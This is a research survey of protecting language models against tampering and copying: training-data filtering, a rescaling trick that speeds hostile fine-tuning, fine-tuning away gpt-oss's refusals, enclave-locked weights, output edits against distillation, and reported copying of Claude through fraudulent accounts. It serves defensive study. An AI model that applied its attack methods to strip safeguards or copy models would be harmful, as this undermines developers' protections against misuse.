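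An attacker's budget should also cover data as well as computing power. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without hazardous material resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The researchers ask whether this is enough, since a few thousand more steps would cost very little. Good data can cost much more. They cite a report that one collection of datasets and tests on hazardous knowledge cost over $200,000 to produce. Forcing an attacker to assemble expert material may therefore deter them more than making them train for longer.

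The argument from copying still holds despite this reply, because it is already about cost. If a defender claims that fine-tuning a protected model would cost $1 million, but an attacker can copy the model for $50,000 and retrain the copy for $500, the attacker needs to spend at most $50,500. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to distil the model. That is reasonable for studying one defence, but it means their results cannot show how safe a published model is overall.

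Providers can manage the limits on interfaces and filters more easily, using money and access rules. They can remove a revealing setting, examine a customer's whole dataset, or pay for a filter as capable as the model. The dual-use argument about individual answers is harder to overcome, because defences that make answers less useful for training an imitator usually make them less useful to everyone else.

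## The case for withholding knowledge and restricting access

Even if a determined attacker can change any weights they hold, a developer can still choose what those weights contain and who receives them. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, decline to publish a model that would be dangerous without its protections, or let customers run it only on hardware that hides the weights. Supporters of one measure do not necessarily support the others, and some also work on built-in resistance.

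### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so for *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford kept such knowledge out of the training data. They excluded specialist biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough for a public test.

The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing two or more of the terms. The stronger of their two filters dropped all of these documents, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining set. The weaker one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its data was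 filtered.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the target subject when they had no list of answers to choose from. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful topics. Filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the target subject after it.

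The result on other abilities is less certain than it sounds, because the models were weaker than other open models of their size and standard benchmarks could miss the effects of removing a twelfth of the documents. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model must be trained on some abusive text to recognise it.

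The main limit of withholding knowledge is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

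The researchers reply that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can also explain the paper and apply it. But a model that lacks knowledge of the field might be worse at finding the paper, since human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no direct test of this in large models.

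### Better filters and cheaper attacks

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training software replaced them with a placeholder that the model was never trained to predict.

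At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size trained, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Dropping whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. The filtered model was also slightly worse at biology. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, contrary to a common worry that a model can't decline what it doesn't understand.

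Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{med}}(\theta),$$

where L_med is the loss on medical text, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the push. The plus sign reverses ordinary training, so the step makes the model worse at medicine. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a model with a billion weights up to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text on which the model was pretrained, so the attack remained very cheap. (These counts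 are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, whose researchers measured answers to test questions instead of the prediction of text.)

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of such attacks. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost $47 to $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, which gives some hope that filtering would be harder to reverse in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if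 the attacker already had suitable text.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenges the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* more directly. Inside a language model, the attention mechanism decides which tokens bear on one another by multiplying a "query" vector q by a "key" vector k. An attacker can multiply the query weights by a number α and divide the key weights by it. Because

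$$(\alpha q)\cdot(k/\alpha) = q\cdot k,$$

the model's answers stay the same, but gradient descent moves through the weights differently. This takes one pass over the weights and no data.

With its weights rescaled (α = 8), the filtered model answered 69.3 per cent of its training questions correctly after 293 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 58.5 per cent without rescaling and 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. The researchers conclude that the measured resistance was an artefact of how the weights were scaled, but a short attack with one training method is too little evidence for that. Some of the gap also remained on questions outside the training set, where the rescaled model reached 54 per cent and the unfiltered model 60 per cent. Still, a developer cannot assume that relearning will be slow if an attacker can speed it up without extra effort.

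The need for suitable data still hinders attackers in some fields, but viral protein sequences are public. The protein models did need training on a family of viruses to predict it well, which suggests that controlling the data for a few dangerous families could work. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

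### Deciding on release as if the protections had failed

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers attacked the model. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), assumes a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data. It excludes only attackers who could build a comparable model from scratch.

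The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities, so the refusals would not have delayed this attacker for long. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they combined specialist questions with practice using a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 competition puzzles that the model had to solve at a computer terminal.

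According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of the two questions behind the release was whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the attacked versions did not reach "High" capability. They scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and about level with it on a set run by the non-profit SecureBio. In simulated company networks, they completed no attack without hints.

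The other question was whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. This applies the retraining bound to release decisions, since one more model changes little if an attacker already has a good alternative. Wallace and colleagues warn that under this rule a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute capability as well.

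The method can underestimate an attacker who has better data or tools. The researchers had little data on real-world hacking and did not try restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Their findings also applied only to one model in the summer of 2025, so a more capable model would need a new test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

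The study also produced some evidence against filtering. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. However, halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether.

### Giving different people different models

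A developer can also reserve a dangerous ability for the users who need it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine a subject to a chosen set of weights. During training, the developer lets text on that subject change only those weights, and sets them to zero whenever the model trains on other text. The rest of the network learns to work without them, so the developer can delete them after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

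Maiwald and colleagues note that, unlike filtering, the method yields two models from one training run. A vetted laboratory could use the complete model, and everyone else the reduced one. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a simpler arrangement for hosted models, in which the provider filters the training data and connects the model to a specialist database only for trusted users. This makes use of filtering's main limitation, which is that the model can still use dangerous information when it is supplied in context.

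Providers can apply the same principle to copying. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes showing full reasoning traces to authorised customers and edited ones to everyone else. The editing is a defence within the model's outputs, but the paper accepts that the problem may also need access control and monitoring. These include account checks and watching traffic for signs of bulk harvesting.

### Running a model inside protected hardware

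*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the Lock-LLM workshop, tries to let customers distil a provider's large model into a small one when they cannot send the provider their data and the provider will not give them the model's weights. Distillation takes place on the customer's device. The large model also runs there, with help from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of the processor that the device's owner and operating system cannot read.

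Running a whole language model in an enclave is about 50 times slower than running it on a graphics chip. DistilLock therefore puts nearly all the work on the ordinary graphics chip, but shuffles the weights first. Let x be a row of numbers entering a layer, W the layer's weights, and π a secret matrix that reorders the entries of x. The owner ships the shuffled weights W′ = πᵀW, and the enclave shuffles the input to match, x′ = xπ. Then

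$$x'W' = x\,\pi\,\pi^{\mathsf T}\,W = xW,$$

because πᵀ undoes π. Someone without the enclave's help feeds in unshuffled numbers and gets nonsense. The enclave has to do this only once per pass through the network, which leaves it with about 1 per cent of the arithmetic or less.

In the tests, a student model could learn from an authorised teacher, but its accuracy collapsed when the teacher was unauthorised. Mohanty and colleagues also tested a thief who stole the shuffled weights and trained them on 1,000 labelled examples per task. The resulting models did no better than models trained from random weights. A thief with the unshuffled weights got about 70 per cent higher accuracy.

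Mohanty and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the enclave, although they acknowledge that it might leak information through side channels, such as the timing of its operations. The attacker has the model's architecture and all the shuffled weights. The chance of guessing the right order is one in d!, where d is the length of the row x, which is hopeless for a real model. But an attacker may be able to infer the order from patterns in the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking a related scheme, ArrowCloak, by exploiting low-rank structure.

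DistilLock also protects the model's weights rather than its abilities. An authorised customer receives the teacher's correct scores for every token, which the thief in the tests never used. A customer with permission to distil the model for one purpose might therefore use them to copy much more of it, unless the owner also limits the number or subject of the queries.

Casper and colleagues describe sixteen open problems in managing published weights, grouped into five stages: choosing training data, training for tamper resistance, testing models under tampering, releasing them gradually, and tracing copies afterwards. One of the problems is how to tie models to particular hardware, which they think could help only in niche uses, partly because small developers may not be able to afford it. They expect tamper resistance at most to make misuse "sufficiently onerous", and they aren't sure it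 can do that.

Gradual release would let developers watch how people use a model while they can still withdraw it. One version keeps some of the network's layers on the provider's server and gives users the rest. This slows the model down because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Nobody knows how many layers a provider must hold back to stop users from reconstructing the missing ones.

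### Objections to withholding and restricting

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission and use it without sending anyone their data. Casper and colleagues cite the safety research that followed the release of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Filtering avoids much of this problem because a developer can still publish the filtered model in full, as *Deep Ignorance* did. Worst-case testing can also support openness, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision to release open weights. The objection is stronger against hardware locks and permanent hosting, which limit outsiders to studying what the provider lets them see.

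Restricting access could also concentrate power. Whoever chooses the trusted laboratories also decides who may do certain kinds of research, and a company might use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. Casper and colleagues respond in part by asking for openness about methods and test results as well as weights. That would help outsiders judge whether a restriction is justified, but it would give them no say in the decision. Limiting restrictions to a few narrow subjects would reduce the harm from bad decisions.

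The hardest objection to withholding knowledge is that some of it has both good and bad uses. The virology that might help an attacker also helps people who make vaccines. Filtering training data by token reduces the damage to neighbouring subjects, and two versions of a model can serve two groups of users, but both methods need a boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse the other. In computer security the boundary may not exist, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

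### Where the three positions part

| Question | Build resistance in | The goals cannot be met as stated | Withhold and restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Misuse costs more than the alternatives, or at least leaves evidence | Literal impossibility is out of reach, so any claim needs a stated budget | An attacker who defeats every protection still gains little |
| Can an answer be useful to a customer and useless for training? | Yes, with a tolerable loss of quality | Usually not | Perhaps not, so control who receives the fullest answers |
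| Does resistance survive attackers who adapt? | It can, with better designs | Tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried | Plan as if it does not |
| Must the dangerous ability be in the model at all? | Usually taken for granted | Removing it may not stop an attacker from relearning it | Often not |

People disagree about what counts as success partly because they have different goals. A company may be satisfied if attackers switch to another model, but a government worried about biological weapons may not be. Experiments can help answer the other three questions.

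Resistance to attack matters less when a model can do its legitimate work without a dangerous ability. Its developer can then withhold the knowledge behind that ability, so an attacker who breaks the model's protections or copies its answers still has to find the knowledge elsewhere. Withholding seems feasible for some specialist biology. But a good programming assistant probably needs most of what a hacker would want from it, so its developer has to rely on resistance to tampering or on control over who can use it.

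## Can a model serve customers without teaching an imitator?

The provider of a hosted model can ban accounts and limit queries. It can also alter the model's answers so that customers can still use them but a student model trained on them learns less. Researchers have proposed about ten ways of doing this since 2025. Most of them work against an imitator who trains on the answers unchanged, but they are much less effective when the imitator cleans the data first.

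### What a defence has to achieve

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, define success by two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S)-\mathrm{Acc}(S_R)>\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T_R)\le\varepsilon.$$

Acc is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. T is the teacher, and T_R is the version customers use, whose answers have been altered. S is a student trained on the teacher's ordinary answers, and S_R is one trained on the altered answers. The provider wants a large δ and a small ε. If the alteration corrects some mistakes, ε can be negative.

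In an invented example, a teacher solves 90 of 100 problems and its student solves 60. The provider decides that the imitator must lose at least δ = 15 points and customers at most ε = 3. When the provider alters the teacher's answers, the teacher solves 88 problems and the student 35, so customers lose 2 points, the imitator loses 25, and the defence passes. The imitator then deletes garbled passages, asks the teacher again wherever an answer is wrong, and has another model rewrite the rest in plain language. A student trained on the cleaned data solves 54 problems, only 6 fewer than the original student, so the defence fails while customers are still 2 points worse off.

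This test should also take into account the student's score before distillation. If the student could already solve 42 problems and distillation lowers that to 35, the imitator will keep the old model, so the real loss is 18 points instead of 25. Some published defences do push students below their starting point, so the reported drop is larger than the protection they give.

The second condition is also incomplete, because it counts only final answers. A teacher whose reasoning is unintelligible still gets a perfect score if its final answers are correct.

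### Choosing words that teach badly

An earlier version of this idea, from before chatbots, was applied to image classifiers. In 2021 another group, also led by a researcher named Ma, trained classifiers it called "nasty teachers". A nasty teacher still gives the right label the highest probability, but its probabilities for the wrong labels are misleading, so a student that imitates the whole distribution learns badly. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal these probabilities, so its provider has to alter the text itself to hinder imitators.

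Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters them one token at a time. The provider keeps a small model, the proxy student, as a stand-in for whatever model the imitator is training. For each candidate token w, the software estimates Δ(w), the amount by which the proxy's error on the target task would rise after one small training step on that token. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, give the general formula. If the teacher otherwise samples from its own unadjusted probabilities p_T, it becomes

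$$\tilde p(w)\;\propto\; p_T(w)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(w)},$$

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Say the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus". The new weights are 0.6 and 0.66, and "thus" becomes the likelier choice, at 52 per cent. Over hundreds of tokens, many such nudges add up to a text that makes a poor lesson.

Allouah and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek teacher and a 3-billion-weight Llama student on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 per cent. A student that trained on all the answers equally reached 34 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without the defence. A student that gave more weight to the more instructive answers reached 52 per cent, with no extra queries. With δ at 20 and ε at 6, the defence would pass against the first student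 and fail badly against the second. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the teacher lost less than a point. The student fell from 15 to 9 per cent with equal weighting, or to 13 per cent if it favoured the more instructive answers. Generating the answers took about three times as long with the defence on GSM8K and nearly four times as long on MATH.

Libon and colleagues instead cleaned the data produced by antidistillation sampling, which often contains passages that repeat the same few words. An imitator can delete these passages for free. At every setting where the teacher stayed at least 70 per cent accurate, deletion alone made the student more accurate than it was before distillation. The researchers then let the imitator query the teacher again after a wrong answer. At the three mildest settings, allowing up to two queries per prompt recovered almost all the lost accuracy.

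For the stronger settings, the researchers calculated how many queries an honest customer would need on average to get a right answer, and gave the imitator the same allowance. If a defended teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, that is about 1.4 queries per question. The student again came close to full recovery. Strengthening the defence therefore gives everybody a reason to query more, which makes the imitator's traffic look more normal. When the interface also let the imitator supply the first word of each answer, the student gained about 5 more points. All this assumes that the imitator can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy in school maths and much harder with essays or legal advice.

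Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper variant that needs no gradients. The provider blends the teacher's probabilities with those of the proxy student p_S,

$$\tilde p(w)\;\propto\; p_T(w)^{\,1-\gamma}\;p_S(w)^{\,\gamma},$$

so that the teacher avoids wording that only a much better model would have chosen. Generation takes 1.6 times as long on GSM8K, and a judge model found the reasoning easier to check than with antidistillation sampling. Against the student that chose its lessons, this defence took 7 points off the student's accuracy and nearly 6 off the teacher's. Few providers would accept that exchange.

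A third method, defensive output generation, retrains the teacher's last layer to make everything it writes hard to learn from. Its inventors presented it at the Lock-LLM workshop. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) retested it on Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, and the average answer to a school maths problem grew from 247 tokens to 1,465, much of it repetition. A student still reached 91 per cent in one of their tests, because the early part of each answer was intact and contained what the student needed.

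### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

A provider can also let the model reason normally and edit the trace before the customer sees it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, look for edits that bother a student model more than a human reader. They start from how much each token moves the student's weights. If the student gave probability p_i to token i and p_y to the token that the teacher actually wrote, the squared size of the gradient on the student's token scores is

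$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y.$$

With only two possible tokens, this is 0.02 when the student gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 when it gave that token a probability of 0.1. The student therefore learns most from the tokens it finds surprising. Many of these are filler, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", that gives a reader almost no information, so Ding and colleagues delete them. They also move each intermediate conclusion in front of its derivation. Mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it, but a model that has to write the conclusion first has no working to base it on.

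A small rewriting model edits the traces, which adds about 4 per cent to the computing required. When Ding and colleagues trained a student model with 32 billion weights on edited traces, it scored 46.9 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, compared with 54.2 per cent when trained on the originals, a difference of about two of the exam's 30 questions. According to Libon and colleagues, the tests used an imitator who asked each question once and filtered nothing.

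Ma and colleagues got much larger drops in student accuracy with a blunter method. They had one language model propose instructions for rewriting reasoning traces, trained three small proxy students on the rewritten traces, and kept the instruction that reduced the students' performance most. That instruction was to use formal, esoteric language that would obscure the reasoning for non-specialists. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then followed it to rewrite the traces of the same 7-billion-weight DeepSeek teacher. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Llama student fell from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, and that of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student fell from 74.9 to 13.6 per cent.

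The teacher's score rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent only because a rewriter seventeen times its size corrected some of its mistakes. A provider is unlikely to keep a better model just to edit the output of the one it sells, so the results from a rewriter as small as the teacher are fairer. With that rewriter, the teacher's score fell 0.7 points to 88.1 per cent, and the Llama student's fell 27.5 points to 30.2 per cent. This is still the best trade-off in this literature.

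This protection may not last. Ma and colleagues tested three imitators that adapt. One paraphrased the traces, one gave more weight to the key steps, and one trained on the final answers alone, but none recovered. However, the paraphraser was a small sentence-level program that damaged the reasoning further, and they did not ask a capable language model to turn the jargon back into plain English.

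It is also unclear why the method works. When the researchers told the teacher to write in the same obscure style from the start, students performed within 3 per cent of those trained on clean traces, so difficult vocabulary can't be the main obstacle. I suspect the rewriter drops or compresses steps, but the experiments do not settle this.

The rewriting also harms customers in a way the accuracy figures don't measure, because the winning instruction was meant to confuse non-specialists. A judge model rated the rewritten traces 3.7 out of 5 for readability, against 4.0 for the originals. Allouah and colleagues, using their own measure of whether a reader can check each step, found that this kind of rewriting can substantially lower a trace's quality.

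### Defences that are hard to notice

An imitator who can spot an altered answer can throw it away and ask again. Hartman and colleagues therefore make detectability part of the problem, which they write as a game:

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\;\inf_{A\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_x\big[L(A(\tilde D);x)\big].$$

The provider chooses a set of answers D̃ from 𝓑, which contains only sets that look enough like the teacher's ordinary output. The imitator then picks the best training method A from 𝓕, which may include filtering and other clean-up, and L is the resulting student's error. This is a stricter standard than δ and ε, which measure a defence against only the one student the researchers trained. But nobody can search every training method, so the formula defines the goal but doesn't provide a way to reach it.

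Hartman and colleagues' practical method deletes sentences that have an outsized influence on the rest of a reasoning trace. They find these sentences by checking which ones the model keeps attending to much later in the trace. They delete expressions of doubt first, then plans, then self-checks, and keep the calculations as long as possible. Ding and colleagues identified some of the same phrases using a different method.

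The final answer is unchanged, so the teacher's measured accuracy stays the same. On MATH and GSM8K, students generally did worse as more sentences were deleted, but a 1-billion-parameter student showed no meaningful loss on MATH. None of the three students showed a meaningful loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Readers also lose more as deletions increase. A judge model scored the MATH traces 4.6 out of 5 before editing, 4.3 after up to five deletions and 2.6 after up to thirty. The short GSM8K solutions fell from 4.9 to 1.1, because thirty deletions left almost no text.

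Hartman and colleagues tested an imitator who asks four times and keeps the longest answer, but the student models did no better. A more natural countermeasure is to have another model fill in the missing steps. There is good reason to expect this to work, because Javaheri and colleagues found that student models learned well from reasoning that a weak model had rebuilt from only summaries.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay spare most customers altogether. Their defence applies only to users whom some other system has flagged as likely imitators. For those users the software adds a "style vector" to the model's activations as it writes:

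$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat v.$$

Here x is the activation at one layer, v̂ is the direction that separates a given style from ordinary answers, and α is the strength. The software switches between four styles from one request to the next. The model may write out its reasoning in fragments, drift into an unrelated subject, give a wrong answer and then retract it, or use dense jargon. When the researchers requested the jargon through a prompt, a user could turn it off by asking for plain English. A user could not do so here, because the change happens inside the network.

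With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, three of the four students lost roughly 9 to 11 per cent on GSM8K, and the strongest lost 6 or 7 per cent. Answers took 18 per cent longer. An older paraphrasing program did not help the imitator, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made the traces easy to learn from again. It was given a general instruction to remove digressions and write plainly, with no description of the four styles. Some of the strangest traces became more useful for training than before, because they were long and detailed.

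The defence also needs a very good detector. When the defence altered half of an imitator's answers or fewer, the students did about as well as with no defence. They did clearly worse only when it altered three-quarters. A customer flagged by mistake would receive solutions that confidently reach a wrong answer before correcting it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In its first four rows the teacher is the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model and the student is Llama 3.2 3B.

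| Defence | Measured by | Test | Teacher | Student | If the imitator adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Allouah and colleagues | GSM8K | 87 → 82 | 57 → 34 | Student recovers to 52 |
| Blending with a proxy student | Allouah and colleagues | GSM8K | 87 → 82 | 57 → 39 | Student recovers to 49 |
| Rewriting in obscure language | Ma and colleagues | GSM8K | 89 → 92 (88 with a small rewriter) | 58 → 9 (30 with a small rewriter) | Weak paraphrasing fails; a strong rewriter is untested |
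| Deleting influential sentences | Hartman and colleagues | MATH | 55, unchanged | Falls as deletions increase | Asking again fails |
| Removing self-talk, reordering | Ding and colleagues | AIME 2024, 32-billion-weight student | Final answers unchanged | 54 → 47 | Untested |
| Style vectors for flagged users | Ngo and Chattopadhyay | GSM8K, four students | Slightly lower | About 6 to 11 per cent lower | A strong rewriter undoes it |

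### Simple defences side by side

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences under identical conditions. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the answers of the teacher, Qwen3-14B, to 10,000 prompts about maths, programming and general tasks. Three of the defences paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom, three replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong ones, two cut them off at a fixed length, and one removed the reasoning. The imitator took no countermeasures.

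Eight of the nine defences barely affected the student. It scored 67.8 per cent in maths without a defence and between 63.4 and 69.4 per cent with one of the eight. Chance could explain most of that spread on a test of 500 questions. The heaviest paraphrasing produced the best score.

Wrong answers offered the worst trade-off between harm to customers and harm to the student. When Jiang corrupted 30 per cent of the responses, the teacher's maths score fell from 78 to about 60 per cent for everyone who used it, while the student's fell from 67.8 to 66.6. In Ma and colleagues' terms, ε was about 18 and δ about 1. The student did become somewhat worse at conversation, where its score fell from 8.2 to 7.6 out of ten.

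Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in maths, where the student's score fell to 31.4 per cent. Its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent. The maths result is hard to interpret because the teacher's own score also fell, from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. The defence removed the reasoning from answers the teacher had already written, so correct final answers should have survived. The teacher's lower score suggests that the defence often deleted or garbled those too. If so, the student learned partly from damaged answers, not just from answers without explanations.

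Jiang concludes that a change that preserves an answer's meaning and correctness also preserves what a student can learn from it, though he presents this as an observation about his own tests. Ma and colleagues' results are a counterexample if their rewriting preserves meaning. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Jiang's paraphraser was instructed to keep the content intact, while Ma and colleagues searched for the instruction that did the most harm. Jiang also began with a larger student that was already trained to follow instructions and so had less to learn from the teacher.

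### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

Commercial providers have mostly chosen to show less of their models' reasoning. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models, and that Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. They also describe a decoy revealed by the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools. A student model trained on such sessions would presumably learn to call those tools.

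Summaries give an imitator less to copy, but it can still learn from them. In Allouah and colleagues' tests on summaries from commercial models, even student models that trained on everything equally gained some ability. An imitator can also expand the summaries before training on them, as Javaheri and colleagues did.

Customers can lose useful detail when they see a summary instead of the original trace. Ding and colleagues split original traces into passages and looked for a close match to each one in the summaries and in traces edited by their own method. At one similarity threshold, 91 per cent of the passages had a match in the edited traces and 18 per cent had one in the summaries. They also asked 31 people to compare versions. Most found the edited traces about as informative as the originals, and participants clearly preferred them to the summaries. A pupil who got a different result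 wants to see where the two solutions differ, and an engineer may need to know which assumption an estimate depends on. A summary can leave out that step or assumption. Hartman and colleagues say that summaries can also introduce errors.

Customers who want only a number or a working program lose very little when the provider hides the model's reasoning. But hiding it also protects the provider less, at least for programming, because the code is itself a worked solution. Jiang's student model learned to program just as well without the explanations. The provider cannot withhold the code, since the customer is paying for it.

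### From small students to large ones

Nearly all these experiments used students with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and most of the evidence comes from maths problems. A company that copies a leading model starts with a far more capable student and wants it to learn more than school arithmetic. The studies conflict on whether the defences would hurt such a student more or less than the smaller ones tested.

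Ma and colleagues report that stronger students lose more accuracy, which is true in percentage points but not clearly true in proportion. Their three students lost 24, 49 and 61 percentage points on GSM8K. As a share of the accuracy each would have had without the defence, those losses were 80, 85 and 82 per cent, which shows no clear trend. They also tried two more capable students, a 4-billion-weight Qwen and an 8-billion-weight Llama that already followed instructions, and both got worse.

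Ngo and Chattopadhyay found the opposite pattern. Their strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost the least on GSM8K, and a Llama model of the same size lost more, so general ability seems to have mattered more than the number of weights. The largest student in any of these studies, Ding and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model, lost 13.5 per cent of its score on a hard exam but was still strong at mathematics.

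Larger imitators can also clean their data better. Anyone who can train a 32-billion-weight student can run the 14-billion-weight rewriter that defeated the style vectors, and can follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues did. Ma and colleagues tested only students that learn by copying text and left other kinds of training to future work.

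## What reduced large-scale copying between 2024 and 2026

Jiang's imitator trained on answers to 10,000 prompts, whereas the companies accused of copying Anthropic's Claude models have collected millions of answers. For most of this period, closing their accounts did little to stop them. Anthropic reported a large fall in copying in October 2026, after it made Claude's reasoning traces much harder to extract. Imitators can still collect ordinary answers, and the reasoning they can still extract may be enough for some purposes.

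### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

OpenAI has complained about unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had carried out over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

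Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through pools of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Accounts in these campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges each in total, which a busy programmer could easily match. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

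Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through the metadata. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A match with named employees is stronger evidence than a match with a product schedule. Anthropic has described these records but not published them, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

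The copying then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write its reasoning into its answers, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
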